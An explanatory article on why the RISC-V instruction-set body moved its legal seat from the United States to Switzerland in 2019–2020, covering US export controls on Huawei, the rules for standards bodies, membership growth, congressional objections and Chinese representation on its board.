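# RISC-V International's move from the United States to Switzerland, 2019–2020

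## What moved, when, and what prompted it

RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is an openly published specification for computer processors. The nonprofit that maintains it was a Delaware corporation, the RISC-V Foundation, which had no factories or chip designs of its own. Since March 2020 it has been a Swiss association with its seat in Zürich, the RISC-V International Association, usually called RISC-V International. The change came while the United States was tightening controls on technology exports to China, and the Foundation's members included the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba.

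### The specification and the body that keeps it

A processor can carry out only a fixed set of basic commands, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. An instruction set architecture, or ISA, specifies those commands. Software prepared for one ISA does not run directly on a chip built for another, so programmers and chip designers both have to settle on an ISA before they start. RISC-V International's FAQ compares the specification to a dictionary, which defines words but cannot run a program. Somebody still has to design the chip's circuits, and that design can be secret and expensive even when the ISA is free.

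The two best-known ISAs are proprietary. Intel and AMD control x86, which most personal computers and servers use. The British company Arm controls the ISA used in nearly all mobile phones and charges chipmakers licence fees and royalties. RISC-V is free to use, and designers may add custom instructions to it. A 2021 RISC-V slide deck hosted by the Linux Foundation, a US nonprofit that supports open-source projects, contrasts the paid licences and limited design freedom of established ISAs with RISC-V's free use and unlimited design freedom. According to the same slide, however, the established ISAs had an extensive stock of software, while RISC-V's was still growing.

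Krste Asanović and two graduate students, Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman, began RISC-V in May 2010 at the University of California, Berkeley, in a laboratory that David Patterson directed. According to RISC-V International, Berkeley effectively put the instruction encoding into the public domain when it published its technical reports, starting in May 2011, and nobody filed patents on the instruction set. Pentagon research money supported later work with RISC-V, and this funding became a point of dispute. The RISC-V Foundation began in 2015 with 36 founding members.

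The Foundation maintained the specification, through working groups in which members drafted and ratified extensions, and licensed the RISC-V trademark to members for products that complied. It did not own the technology, as Reuters noted in November 2019 in a report that the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo ran as *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. Reuters likened the Foundation to the groups behind Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. More than 325 companies and other entities then paid to be members, including Qualcomm, the Dutch chipmaker NXP and the two Chinese firms. A company that lost its membership could have gone on making RISC-V chips, but it would have lost its license to use the trademark and its place in the groups that wrote the next version of the specification.

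### Huawei and the standards bodies in 2019

In May 2019, it became urgent to know whether a US-based standards body could keep a Chinese company in such groups. The rules at issue were the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. The EAR govern goods, software and "technology", meaning technical knowledge, so an American engineer who explains an unpublished design to a foreign company, even by telephone, may be exporting it. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations to which exports subject to the EAR generally need a licence.

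Under section 734.7 of the EAR, the regulations generally do not apply to published technology, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. An example is a finished standard that anyone can download, which Huawei could read as freely as anyone else.

On 16 May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List. Huawei belonged to more than 400 standards bodies in information and communications technology, most of them headquartered in the United States, according to *26 Consortia Request Department of Commerce to Exempt Standards Development*, a June 2019 post on a blog for standards professionals. Penalties for an unlicensed disclosure to a listed company could exceed $1 million and include prison.

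Four days later BIS issued a temporary general licence, valid until 19 August. It allowed engagement with Huawei when necessary to develop 5G mobile standards in a "duly recognized" international body. The licence was of limited use because it did not mention memory cards, display cables or processors, and hundreds of bodies with Huawei as a member did no work related to 5G. Even those that did could not be sure which work counted as 5G or whether BIS would recognise them.

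The exception for published technology covers a published standard but may not cover the discussions that produce it. Before there is a document to publish, engineers spend months exchanging drafts and test results and explaining why their own products need a feature done a certain way. Many consortia (industry groups that anyone may join, usually for a fee) hold these discussions among members only. If a US chip company describes an unpublished technique in such a meeting and a Huawei engineer is listening, the company has disclosed it to a listed entity, even if the final standard is made public a year later.

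Organisations reacted differently. The standards arm of the engineering society IEEE concluded that Huawei could stay in technical activities open to non-members. Some consortia suspended Huawei, and others kept it out of technical work. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, took the most relaxed view. Hill's *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* reports that ANSI's president, Joe Bhatia, wrote to the Commerce Department that open and unrestricted standards work was unaffected. Bhatia relied on earlier Treasury guidance about a similar regime, and on the practice of the international body ISO, whose committees treat information as public at every stage. This argument was harder to make for a consortium with members-only working groups.

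Twenty-six consortia wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, on 14 June. The signatories included the HDMI Forum, the Ethernet Alliance and the SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards. They asked for a clear statement that open-enrolment, consensus-based standards development was exempt from the Entity List, and warned that the work might otherwise move to other countries. The RISC-V Foundation did not sign.

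BIS replied in August, and did not grant the exemption. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* Context, the label on the organisation makes no difference. What counts is whether somebody discloses technology that is subject to the EAR and is not publicly available. If a listed company takes part, the examples of what needs a licence include:

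- non-public working groups and committee meetings in which such technology changes hands;
- e-mails that contain it, and documents in a closed repository;
- presentations in non-public settings;
- position papers and drafts that disclose it, where nobody intends to make it public.

The last example seems to allow drafts intended for publication. It is less clear whether closed meetings about such drafts are allowed, and standards lawyers told Reuters that the rules remained confusing.

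The Foundation's specifications were public, and RISC-V International now drafts them on GitHub, a code-sharing site where outsiders can comment. But the Foundation's members wrote them in working groups. It had more than 25 groups and committees in 2019, according to its tax return for that year on Siviq, a website that republishes US nonprofits' filings. If an American member disclosed an unpublished detail in one of them with Huawei present, that could have met the BIS test.

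### From the 2018 summit to the Zürich register

The Foundation made its intention to move known at its summit in Santa Clara, California, in December 2018, five months before Huawei's listing, so the listing did not start the move. The Foundation had no chief executive then, and its *Martin Fink Appointed Interim CEO* records that the board began searching for one only after the summit. The Foundation later announced that Calista Redmond, who came from IBM, would succeed Fink. She became the public spokesperson for the move, though she had not been in charge when it began.

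Accounts differ on what happened at the summit. RISC-V International writes in its own history that it "first mentioned our intentions to move" there. Reuters similarly reported that the Foundation announced it would look for a "neutral" country, then formally chose Switzerland in 2019. But Mott, in *RISC-V Plans to Move From the US to Switzerland*, cited the Foundation's website for the claim that it had voted at the summit to move to Switzerland, and TechSpot's *The RISC-V standards body is moving to Switzerland* (2019) also dated a vote to 2018. An announcement followed by a later decision is more likely, since Reuters had interviewed Redmond and the organisation's current wording agrees with that version. An early vote in principle would be compatible with both accounts. Reuters dated the formal decision only to "earlier this year", so it may have come before or after Huawei's listing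 on 16 May.

The decision attracted little notice until Reuters reported it, on 25 November 2019 according to The Elec, a Korean electronics news site. Redmond told Reuters that the board had approved the move unanimously after foreign members voiced concern about possible US trade curbs, but would not name those members. Redmond expected the last Swiss approvals by the end of November.

The Swiss association's statutes are dated 30 January 2020, and it entered the canton's commercial register on 6 March, according to the *Tagesregister* (2020) of the Handelsregister des Kantons Zürich. It is a *Verein*, an ordinary Swiss association, funded by membership fees and registered at the address of a Zürich law firm. The entry lists seven board members, all US citizens living in the United States: five in California, one in Texas and one in Massachusetts. Asanović was president and Patterson vice-president.

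### What changed in the organisation

In August 2020, *Welcoming RISC-V International Board Members* (Redmond, 2020) named 16 directors, including five of the original seven. *One on One with RISC-V CTO Mark Himelstein* (Dahad, 2020) described them as appointments to the new legal entity as it moved away from the old Foundation. By the affiliations Redmond gave, eight came from organisations run from the United States, two from Europe (Barcelona and Munich) and six from Asia. The six from Asia represented Huawei, Alibaba, the chip company StarFive, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shenzhen research laboratory RIOS Lab and the Taiwanese processor firm Andes Technology. Redmond had promised Reuters that Europeans and Asians would join the board after the move, but Reuters had been unable to establish whether any Chinese company would be among them.

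Reuters counted seven directors in November 2019, and the Zürich register lists seven in March 2020. The Foundation's tax return for 2019 lists 15, including Huawei's Naxin Zhang, which would mean that the board had grown before the move. But those 15 are exactly the board of August 2020 without the director from Alibaba, so the return probably lists the directors in office when it was filed.

The membership structure changed along with the seat. In the Foundation's returns, each "platinum" member could appoint a director. The association has three classes, Premier, Strategic and Community, and RISC-V International's *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2022), last amended in May 2026, set out what each class pays and gets:

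| Class | Annual fee | Say in the board |
|---|---|---|
| Premier, with board seat | at least $250,000 | appoints one director |
| Premier, standard | $100,000 | votes with Strategic members for three directors |
| Strategic | $5,000 to $35,000, by number of employees | votes with standard Premier members for the same three |
| Community (individuals, nonprofits, universities) | none | elects two directors |

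The fees may have been different in 2020, but the board in August of that year already had three directors elected by Strategic members and two from the Community class. Under the current rules, a company gets a board seat by paying the top fee or winning an election. No seat depends on nationality, except that the rules provide for a Swiss-resident director if Swiss law requires one.

RISC-V International (2020) called the new structure "more inclusive" and reported in December 2020 that membership had more than doubled within a year, to 1,000. Only 222 of those members were organisations, fewer than the 325 paying entities Reuters had counted a year before. The two figures may measure different things, but much of the growth must have come from individuals, who join for free. North America had 31 percent of the members, Europe 33 percent and Asia-Pacific 37 percent.

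The Delaware corporation lasted about half a year after the registration in Zürich. Its last US tax return, for 2020, is also on Siviq. In 2020 the board voted to transfer all of the Foundation's assets and operations to the Swiss association, and the return gives 11 September as the date of the distribution. The Foundation had begun the year with liabilities of $918,512 and assets of $589,986, and the association took over a net deficit of $146,342. The Foundation marked the return as final and reported that it had ceased operations. This establishes that it handed over everything and stopped work, but not that the state of Delaware had formally dissolved it.

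Neither the Foundation nor the association had staff on its own payroll. The Foundation reported no employees for 2019 or 2020 and contracted out its management. It had hired the Linux Foundation after its own membership grew by 50 percent in 2018, according to that year's return on Siviq. The association's US tax returns for 2021 to 2024, collected in ProPublica's *Risc V International Association Verein*, show no salaries. In 2024 it paid the Linux Foundation $4.9 million for management services, out of total spending of $7.6 million, according to its return on Siviq.

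The people who ran the association largely stayed where they were. Notices on Moneyhouse's *RISC-V International Association* page show that Redmond entered the Swiss register as chief executive in August 2020 with an address in Silver Spring, Maryland. Nobody living in Switzerland appeared in the association's entry until June 2024. The three managing directors added in October 2025 lived in California and Munich, and the association's Zürich address was still that of a law firm. The association's US tax return for 2024 gave a mailbox in Wilmington, Delaware.

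## The case for moving

RISC-V International kept its US contractor and most of its first directors, so the case for moving has to depend on the legal seat alone. Calista Redmond made a modest case in the Reuters interview that Prothom Alo carried, calling the change of incorporation "an insurance policy". She said that the Foundation's international work had met no restrictions so far, and that she did not yet see a "credible threat" to it. But she said members were "concerned about possible geopolitical disruption", and the Foundation had heard from around the world that they would be "a lot more comfortable" if it were not incorporated in the United States.

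### What the insurance was for

It may seem odd to insure access to a specification that anyone can download. But a company that bases a processor on RISC-V commits itself for years. It designs circuits, adapts software and counts on later extensions that suit both. A US measure against a Delaware corporation might have cost a foreign member its place in the groups that write those extensions. (How far US law could still reach the members of a Swiss association is a separate matter.)

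RISC-V International gives much the same reason on its website, where it says it heard concerns in 2018 and 2019 that investment in RISC-V "must come with IP access continuity", meaning assurance that nobody will later cut off access to the intellectual property. It describes the move as managing risk for a community investing for the next 50 years or more. It adds that there had been no US export restrictions on RISC-V, that it had complied with all US laws, and that the move "does not circumvent any existing restrictions".

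The organisation went further in an e-mail to members on 17 March 2020. A Chinese electronics site printed the full text in *RISC-V基金会正式宣布:总部迁往瑞士* ("RISC-V Foundation officially announces: headquarters moving to Switzerland", 2020). According to the e-mail, people had cited possible disruption as a reason to hold back investment and adoption. If so, the fear was already slowing both although no government had acted, and a new legal seat could help by calming it. The organisation did not name anyone who had held back or say how much money was involved. It wrote that it chose Switzerland for the country's support of open-source technology and collaboration and for its low risk of geopolitical disruption.

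Mark Himelstein, who became chief technology officer in June 2020, was franker, telling Dahad in EE Times' *Q&A with RISC-V CTO Mark Himelstein* (2020) that nothing then in force would have stopped the organisation doing business in the United States and that the move had not altered its operations. He said it gave members "comfort" because they were less exposed to future changes. Himelstein compared the situation with the export controls of the 1990s, when he ran the Solaris operating system at Sun Microsystems. By his account, Sun could not sell certain security software into China as part of a proprietary operating system, but could do so as open source. In that example, though, publishing the software solved the problem without Sun having to move.

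### Whether the reasons fit together

Most of these statements are compatible. An organisation can move as a precaution, so the absence of a threat in 2019 does not count against Redmond's reason. The organisation's claim that it did not move because of "any one country, company, government, or event" is harder to reconcile with the others. This claim was already on the Foundation's website in November 2019, when Mott presented it alongside Redmond's remarks.

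The dates partly support the claim. The Foundation announced its intention to move before Huawei's listing, though the listing may have influenced the formal decision.

The claim about countries and governments is harder to accept, because the members Redmond quoted were uneasy about incorporation in the United States in particular. The claim seems true only if it means that the complaints came from several countries and that no particular US measure prompted the move.

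The claim about companies is impossible to check because Redmond declined to say which members had prompted the move. The Foundation was protecting an international membership, as she said, if universities and chipmakers from many countries had asked for the move, but if the request came mainly from Huawei and Alibaba, it was making sure it could keep two Chinese companies. She may have had good reason not to name them, since any member she named would have attracted attention in Washington.

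The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Sustaining Standards Leadership* (2025) that RISC-V International moved to avoid potential breaches of US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. That motive concerns the organisation's own legal risk, whereas Redmond described members' fear of losing access. Huawei's listing cannot explain an intention announced five months earlier, though it could have strengthened the board's resolve in 2019.

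### Members and outside observers

Reuters quoted two of the Foundation's members, including Huawei, whose spokesman said that the company supported Switzerland as "a neutral venue for open source development". Huawei had been on the Entity List for six months and had an obvious interest in such a venue, so its support is weak evidence of what other members wanted.

Lars Reger, chief technology officer of the Dutch chipmaker NXP, told Reuters that customers had been asking where the technology in its chips came from because they did not want a future trade dispute to cut them off. This is better evidence for Redmond's account, because it shows the same worry among a European company's customers. But Reger was talking about the origin of technology, and moving the Foundation would not change the fact that RISC-V came from Berkeley. Reuters did not report that NXP had asked for the move. Alibaba,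 which had claimed in July 2019 to have developed the fastest RISC-V processor to date, declined to comment.

People outside the Foundation made a broader argument. William Reinsch, who was in charge of export administration at the Commerce Department under President Clinton, took the move as a message to the government. He said that if it clamps down too tightly, companies have choices, including going overseas. The analyst Jack Gold similarly said in Fierce Sensors' *RISC-V moves to neutral Switzerland over trade disruption* that people find ways around barriers to the exchange of ideas. His wording fits awkwardly with the organisation's insistence that it was not circumventing anything. Reinsch's warning is also hard to act on, given Redmond's account. No US rule had restricted the Foundation's work, so the government could not have kept it simply by loosening one. It would have had to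 convince foreign members that no such rule was coming.

Brad Biddle, a lawyer for several standards groups, described the same fear that the 26 consortia had raised with the Commerce Department, that closed-door discussions might count as illegal transfers of technology. This risk falls on the standards group and its American participants, who could break an unclear rule without meaning to. Moving the group abroad removes that risk only if the rule applies to the discussions because the group is based in the United States.

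Morgan Reed, president of The App Association, a group that receives funding from Apple and Microsoft, defended Chinese participation in the Foundation. Reed compared the Foundation's work to the joint development of Wi-Fi standards by US and Chinese companies, and said China is too important as a manufacturer and as a market to exclude from standards work. This argument supports the move only if the Foundation risked losing its Chinese members by staying in Delaware. In November 2019 Redmond was describing that as a possibility, and no restriction was yet in place.

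### Membership before and after the move

Membership growth seems to be the strongest figure in favour of the move. Redmond (2024), in *RISC-V CEO Calista Redmond resigns after 5+ years of progress*, wrote that membership had grown from 236 when she arrived in March 2019 to over 4,600, in 70 countries. CSIS gave the same figures in 2025. Reuters' figure of more than 325 is for paying members eight months after Redmond arrived, so it does not necessarily contradict hers.

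But membership was already doubling every year before the move. *RISC-V Ecosystem Surpasses 100 Members Globally* (RISC-V Foundation, 2017) reported that November that membership had grown more than 120 percent in a year. The RISC-V Foundation (2019) reported over 235 members that February, again more than twice as many as a year before. By early 2020 the Foundation, still under its old name, had more than 531 members.

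Membership at first grew about as fast after the move as it had before. Redmond (2021) gave a growth rate of 133 percent for 2020 in *RISC-V*, a set of slides from March 2021. RISC-V International (2021) reported growth of 130 percent for 2021, which brought total membership to 2,478. These rates are rough because the organisation gave two different totals for December 2020, 1,000 in a press release and nearly 1,400 in the slides. From the end of 2021 to the end of 2024, membership grew by about 23 percent a year. The date of the move cannot be inferred from these figures.

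The free membership class introduced with the move makes the totals even harder to compare. Redmond's slides show that of the nearly 1,400 members in December 2020, more than 1,000 were individuals and 78 were universities, laboratories or similar bodies. The remaining categories add up to only 163 companies. The number of companies did not necessarily fall, because the 325 paying members of 2019 may have included universities that later joined for free. The organisation also required every member to sign up again with the Swiss association by the end of August 2020, and some may not have done so.

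Individuals still paid nothing in 2024, according to RISC-V International's *Individual Membership*, so the total of 4,600 includes people who had joined for free. The organisation has since limited individual membership to a small group of people who regularly contribute to the specifications, according to its *Benefits of Membership*. It now encourages individuals to join a free programme for news and events, which its *Become a RISC-V Insider* distinguishes from membership. The earlier rise in the total therefore did not show that thousands of companies had joined, and a later drop would not show that companies were leaving.

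Other developments in these years would have drawn members to the RISC-V organisation whether it was based in Delaware or Zürich. In 2020 the US chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion, which, according to the technology news site TNW, raised doubts about whether Arm would keep treating its customers equally. Governments were also promoting RISC-V. CSIS lists Chinese incentives for chip designers, a national programme in India and a European project backed by €240 million.

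Companies that joined or invested after March 2020 and gave the Swiss seat as their reason would be evidence that the move helped. Swissinfo's *How Switzerland could shape the chip industry’s power balance*, from March 2026, comes fairly close to providing such evidence. Frank Gürkaynak of the Swiss technical university ETH Zurich said that companies, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the most sophisticated chips, will not consider an open standard unless they are convinced that it is properly governed and will remain stable. This supports Redmond's idea that investors care about the organisation behind the standard, but it concerns governance in general rather than the Swiss seat. Alessandro Aimar, founder of the Swiss start-up Synthara, welcomed no longer having to depend on an architecture whose supply the United States could restrict. That benefit comes from the open specification,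 which Synthara could have used just as freely when the Foundation was in Delaware.

CSIS counted 24 members in Premier, the highest-paying tier, in 2025. Twelve were based in China, nine in the United States and one each in Taiwan, Brazil and Spain. At the published fees, the 12 Chinese members would together pay at least $1.2 million a year. China's share of the whole membership was much smaller, about 17 percent, the organisation's chief executive told eeNews Europe. So the Chinese companies with the most at stake did stay, and they paid for influence. That would be expected if the move had reassured them, but they might also have stayed if the organisation had remained a Delaware corporation, since nobody had ordered it to expel them.

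### How Gallo and Qi describe cooperation in 2026

Andrea Gallo, chief executive since May 2025, speaks less about risk than Redmond did, and RISC-V International no longer describes the move as insurance. Gallo told Swissinfo that the association follows each country's trade rules, and called the Swiss location "testament to our neutrality". The association's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026) likewise states that the move "reinforced" RISC-V's position as a standard independent of any single company or country.

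In July 2026 an interviewer for Investment Reports (2026) asked Gallo whether regulation or geopolitics had become a bottleneck for RISC-V. "Not at all," Gallo replied, and said companies could invest locally in their own designs while collaborating globally on the standard. Gallo also cited the recognition of RISC-V International as a submitter of specifications by a joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, in a ballot that Moore (2026) dates to September 2025. The organisation may now propose its specifications as international standards, but a Swiss address was not enough to win this status, and it had to document how it makes decisions. Moore also reports that Asia, the Americas and Europe each account for a third of the membership, close to the split in December 2020.

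Alibaba, which had declined to comment in 2019, was by then speaking publicly. Shen (2026), in *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*, reports that Qi Xiaoning, an Alibaba vice-president, said in a speech on 7 July that major companies from the United States, China, India, Brazil and Europe were working "as one unified ecosystem", and that collaboration was "already the reality". Shen also notes that one reason RISC-V is popular in China is that Beijing and local businesses want to rely less on foreign proprietary technology as Washington tightens its controls. That aim is compatible with collaboration, since a Chinese company can help write a shared standard and use it to replace an imported processor.

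Gallo and Qi both have reason to describe the situation as calm, since Gallo's organisation depends on membership fees and Alibaba designs RISC-V processors. Still, they describe the collaboration that Redmond wanted to protect, and it has survived six years of worsening relations between the United States and China. It might also have survived if the Foundation had stayed in Delaware and the US government had never acted against it.

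## The case against moving, and the replies

Two Republican members of Congress criticized the move in the same Reuters report in which Redmond explained it. Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin said the Chinese Communist Party was "trying to circumvent our export control system" to support Huawei and similar threats. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas called moving the Foundation to keep its Chinese members "short-sighted at best", and said it would be "completely outrageous" if American public funds had helped to develop the technology. According to Prothom Alo's version of the report, some Republican lawmakers also feared that the United States would lose influence over a basic technology and that Chinese members would steer it to suit China's chip industry.

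### Helping China around export controls

Redmond replied by e-mail that RISC-V was open source and available to anyone, so she did not see how the move could harm the US national interest. She said Chinese companies had had access to the architecture since its creation.

Redmond was right about the published specification. But members also take part in working groups, where Huawei could hear unpublished ideas and propose extensions that suited its own chips. Gallagher's objection is strongest on this point. If US rules would have forced a Delaware foundation to exclude Huawei from those groups, and a Swiss association could let it stay, the move preserved access that the Entity List is meant to cut off. That depends on whether the rules apply to the organisation or to the American engineers taking part.

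The risk also depends on how much a Chinese company could learn by taking part. CSIS argues that members can write the standard without sharing confidential information, because their sensitive technology is in the processors they build on it. An engineer could still reveal more than necessary, but a company has little reason to give a competitor its best ideas.

In May 2022, Pan cited experts in the South China Morning Post who said that RISC-V would not shield Chinese firms from all sanctions, because the United States dominates chip-design software.

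### Who paid for RISC-V

Cotton's charge about public money was conditional, and whether it holds depends on which part of the work he meant. According to RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V*, the Berkeley laboratory where the ISA began received $10 million over five years from Intel and Microsoft, plus money from other companies and the State of California. The laboratory's project as a whole received no federal funding.

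The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, provided some money to Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman, the two students who started RISC-V with Asanović. The money came from a programme on photonics, the use of light to carry data. By the organisation's account, it paid for part of building the processors but none of the work on the ISA. DARPA then helped fund the laboratory's successor, which Asanović led from 2013 to 2018 and which built several RISC-V processors. The organisation says the researchers had not contracted to deliver the ISA under any of these projects, but it acknowledges that DARPA money "played a significant role in its later development".

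The distinction between the ISA and the processors is weak because the same two students worked on both, and the organisation has an interest in making it. California's contribution was also American public money, though Cotton may have meant only federal funds. The Jamestown Foundation's *Examining China’s Grand Strategy for RISC-V* goes back further, to the Berkeley research of the 1980s, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation funded and on which RISC-V built. American public funds therefore helped, indirectly at first and directly later.

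US government funding for RISC-V research does not imply that the move took something from taxpayers. A DARPA spokesman told Reuters that the agency had wanted the results of its RISC-V funding to be open to businesses and researchers in any country. According to RISC-V International, the grants were for basic research, which universities are normally free to publish, and the government kept the right to use the results. The organization also argues that an open ISA saves taxpayers money on military systems and lets the government build processors it can trust. The US Air Force developed its own open ISA several decades ago for the same reasons.

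The Foundation had never owned the ISA and so could not take it abroad. It handed over a trademark, a set of working groups and more debts than assets. Cotton's complaint would be stronger if it were about control, since American money helped make the standard valuable and Americans might now have less say in it.

### The campaign of 2023

In October 2023 Gallagher, by then chairman of the House select committee on China, said the Commerce Department should require "any American person or company" to get an export licence before working with Chinese entities on RISC-V, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. His proposal would have restricted Americans rather than the association in Zürich. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he would pursue legislation if the department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not act.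 Republican Senator Marco Rubio and Democratic Senator Mark Warner also called for action.

Eighteen lawmakers from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 1 November. Western companies dominate chip design, and in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023) this dominance is a "chokepoint" that the United States had used in its export controls. The lawmakers feared that RISC-V would remove it, since a Chinese company needs no US licence to design a chip around an open ISA. The full letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) also published, offers several pieces of evidence:

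- China reportedly accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022.
- A leading Chinese academic, Ni Guangnan, had linked RISC-V to "technological self-reliance".
- Biren, a Chinese AI chip company on the Entity List, was reportedly working with RISC-V.
- A new Chinese industry committee on RISC-V included HiSilicon and the National University of Defense Technology, both on the Entity List.

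All of this concerns the open specification and what Chinese organisations do with it, so the lawmakers could have written the same list if the Foundation had stayed in Delaware. They discussed the move itself in only half a sentence, suggesting without evidence about motive that the organisation had gone to Switzerland "potentially in an anticipatory move" to escape US restrictions. Redmond's "insurance policy" was also a precaution against restrictions that did not yet exist, so the two accounts differ mainly over whether the precaution was legitimate.

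Jack Kang, a vice-president of SiFive, the California company founded by RISC-V's inventors, told Reuters that restrictions would be a "tremendous tragedy", comparable to "banning us from working on the internet". SiFive sells RISC-V designs and had much to lose. Weeks before the letter, Redmond had answered the October calls in a blog post, which Nellis (2023) reported in *Risc-V group warns against US restrictions*. She compared RISC-V with Ethernet, the standard for wired networks. Fudzilla's *RISC-V International warns about US interference in development* quotes her warning that an "unprecedented restriction in open standards" would reduce access to products and talent worldwide. In a later article, Redmond added that companies compete through the processors they build, not through the ISA, and that a country gains influence over a standard by contributing to it.

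Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American engineer who designs and sells electronics, wrote to the White House as a small-business owner. In bunnie studios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, he compared the standard to a published book, which nobody can keep out of an enemy's hands. His own products used a RISC-V processor design developed in Europe. He argued that if restrictions made American companies give up RISC-V, many would have to pay royalties to Arm, a foreign company. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned in July 2024 that US companies might have to develop expensive chips for two different standards, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Don’t Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says* (2024).

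### Whether RISC-V mattered for AI chips

The lawmakers wanted to protect export controls aimed mainly at AI chips. In 2024 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, questioned whether RISC-V had much to do with such chips. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD typically use in-house ISAs for specialised AI chips, while companies that license an ISA, or adopt RISC-V to avoid paying for one, mostly design general-purpose processors. CSET concluded that RISC-V did not present a threat "yet". It worried that BIS did not intend to loosen its performance threshold, so ordinary processors would eventually become fast enough to need a licence for export to China. RISC-V could then help Chinese companies design their own.

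CSET's distinction has since become less clear. Asanović, a co-founder of SiFive, wrote in RISC-V International's annual report for 2025 that almost every new AI accelerator project he had seen was using RISC-V. But a chip can use RISC-V without relying on it for the main calculations. Nvidia, for example, shipped a billion RISC-V cores in 2024 in its graphics chips, where they handle tasks such as power management and security.

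The association's members are also working on standard instructions for multiplying matrices, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. Until now, companies have added their own instructions. If AI chip designers adopt the shared ones, RISC-V will matter more to US export controls than it did when CSET wrote. A Chinese designer would still need a factory able to make the chip, and the controls also cover chipmaking equipment.

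### The Commerce Department's review

The lawmakers had asked for answers by 1 December 2023. The Commerce Department replied in April 2024, and Reuters saw a copy of the reply. The department was reviewing potential risks and whether it had suitable powers to address them, according to the Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today as *US reviews risks of China’s use of RISC-V chip technology* (2024). It also said it had to avoid harming US companies in the international groups that work on RISC-V. Earlier controls on 5G technology had made it harder for American firms to take part in standards bodies with Chinese members, and the department did not want to repeat that.

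The department does not appear to have published any result of the review, and no rule or bill specifically on RISC-V seems to have followed by December 2026. Congress and the department focused on the chips themselves. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control bills in April 2026 to close loopholes that give China access to US technology such as Nvidia's chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Lawfare describes as Congress's answer to the administration's new policy on chip exports, also concerns finished chips.

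On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American AI chips remotely. Representative John Moolenaar, who had signed the 2023 letter and now chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". His statement in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) does not mention RISC-V.

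### Influence over the standard

Warner (2025) raised the subject again in a letter to the head of BIS on 30 September 2025, listing the move to Switzerland among the developments that worried him. He wrote that Chinese firms made up "nearly half" of RISC-V International's board, including Huawei and the processor company Phytium, both on the Entity List. He asked BIS to consider using its export powers where US firms contribute to projects that companies on that list help to govern.

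*Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2025) distinguishes open source, to which Warner did not object as such, from membership organisations run by companies, some of which it likens to "economic cartels". Redmond's 2019 reply that anybody can use RISC-V does not answer Warner's objection, which was about who decides what goes into the standard.

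Premier members have the most direct say. Each names a delegate to the Technical Steering Committee, according to RISC-V International, and those that pay the higher fee also appoint a director. The committee sets technical direction and ratifies specifications. The board sets strategy and approves the most important items, such as major extensions and the "profiles" that list the features software developers can rely on.

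Half of the Premier members that CSIS counted in 2025 were Chinese. Pan found the same share among 20 members in May 2022, and the South China Morning Post's *Tencent joins open-source chip design community RISC-V* put the figure at 13 of 25 later that year. The comparison from before the move is the RISC-V Foundation's February 2019 list of its 19 top-tier members. The table compares these figures with the committee's voters, from RISC-V International's *2026-05-06 TSC Meeting*, and the directors on its governance page in November 2026, classified by the organisation each person represents.

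| Date | Group | Total | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Top-tier members | 19 | at least 2 | at least 11 |
| May 2022 | Premier members | 20 | 10 | not given |
| Late 2022 | Premier members | 25 | 13 | not given |
| 2025 | Premier members | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| May 2026 | Technical Steering Committee voters | 29 | 12 | 9 |
| November 2026 | Directors | 22 | 6 | 9 |

The first two rows support the critics' argument. The Chinese share of the top tier rose from about a tenth to a half in just over three years, and the move took place during that period. The move did not necessarily cause the rise, because US controls on China were also tightening, which gave Chinese companies a reason to invest in an ISA that nobody could withhold from them. Since 2022 the share has stayed at about half.

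On the board, Chinese organisations held five of the 16 seats in August 2020 and six of the 22 in November 2026, so their share fell slightly. Warner's "nearly half" would fit the Premier members better than the directors. CSIS found the United States slightly ahead in the same year, both on the board and in the membership overall. Still, Reuters reported in November 2019 that all seven directors were based in North America, and by November 2026 American organisations held nine of the 22 seats. The critics were right that the United States would lose some formal control, and Redmond had said openly that Europeans and Asians would join the board.

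All six Chinese directors hold seats that come with Premier membership. Members elect another five directors, and RISC-V International's *2026 Board of Directors Elections* (2026) shows that candidates from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a Shanghai processor centre stood that summer. Neither was on the board in November, when two representatives of American companies and three Europeans held the elected seats.

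Chinese organisations have more votes than American ones on the Technical Steering Committee, but they are well short of a majority, and the chair comes from Qualcomm. Seven of the nine American delegates attended the meeting of 6 May 2026, but only five of the 12 Chinese delegates did. Huawei's and Tencent's delegates were absent. This was one routine meeting, and it began at 11 p.m. Beijing time, which may explain some of the absences.

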